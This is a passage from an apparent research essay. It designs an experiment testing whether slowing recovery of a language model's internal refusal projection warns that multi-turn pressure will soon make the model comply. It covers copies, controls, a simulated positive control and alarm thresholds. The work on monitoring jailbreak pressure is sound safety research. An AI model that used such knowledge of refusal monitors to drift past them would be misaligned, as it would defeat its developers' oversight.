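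The test would need many copies. If the projection varies between copies with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the means of 200 nudged and 200 untouched copies has a standard error of 0.1, which is too large to detect most of the later values in the upper row. With 5,000 of each, the standard error falls to 0.02. The experimenter should also record the harm and persona projections and the log-odds of refusing, in case refusal becomes unstable along a direction that the refusal projection doesn't measure.

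Conversations that never fail are needed as controls. Some should apply the same pressure to requests that the model continues to refuse, and others should contain neutral text of the same length. If a conversation fails at turn 9, the experimenter would also examine the turns before turn 9 in its matched controls. Turn 9 in the controls then serves the same purpose as the false seizure times used by Wilkat and colleagues. If recovery slows equally in the failed conversations and their controls, the cause is probably length or pressure rather than an approaching tipping point.

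The analysis also needs checking. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) included artificial data as a positive control, to test whether its methods could detect slowing down. For refusal, the experimenter could do the same by simulating the one-variable model with the planned number of copies and turns. The analysis should detect an approaching tipping point when k = 3 and none when k = 1.5, even though recovery slows somewhat in both cases.

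To test whether slowing recovery is a useful warning, an experimenter would set the alarm threshold so that few conversations without a compliant reply trigger it. The experimenter would then count the turns between the alarm and the first compliant reply, and do the same for a simpler alarm triggered by a low refusal projection. If the simpler alarm gives as much notice, developers have no practical reason to measure recovery.
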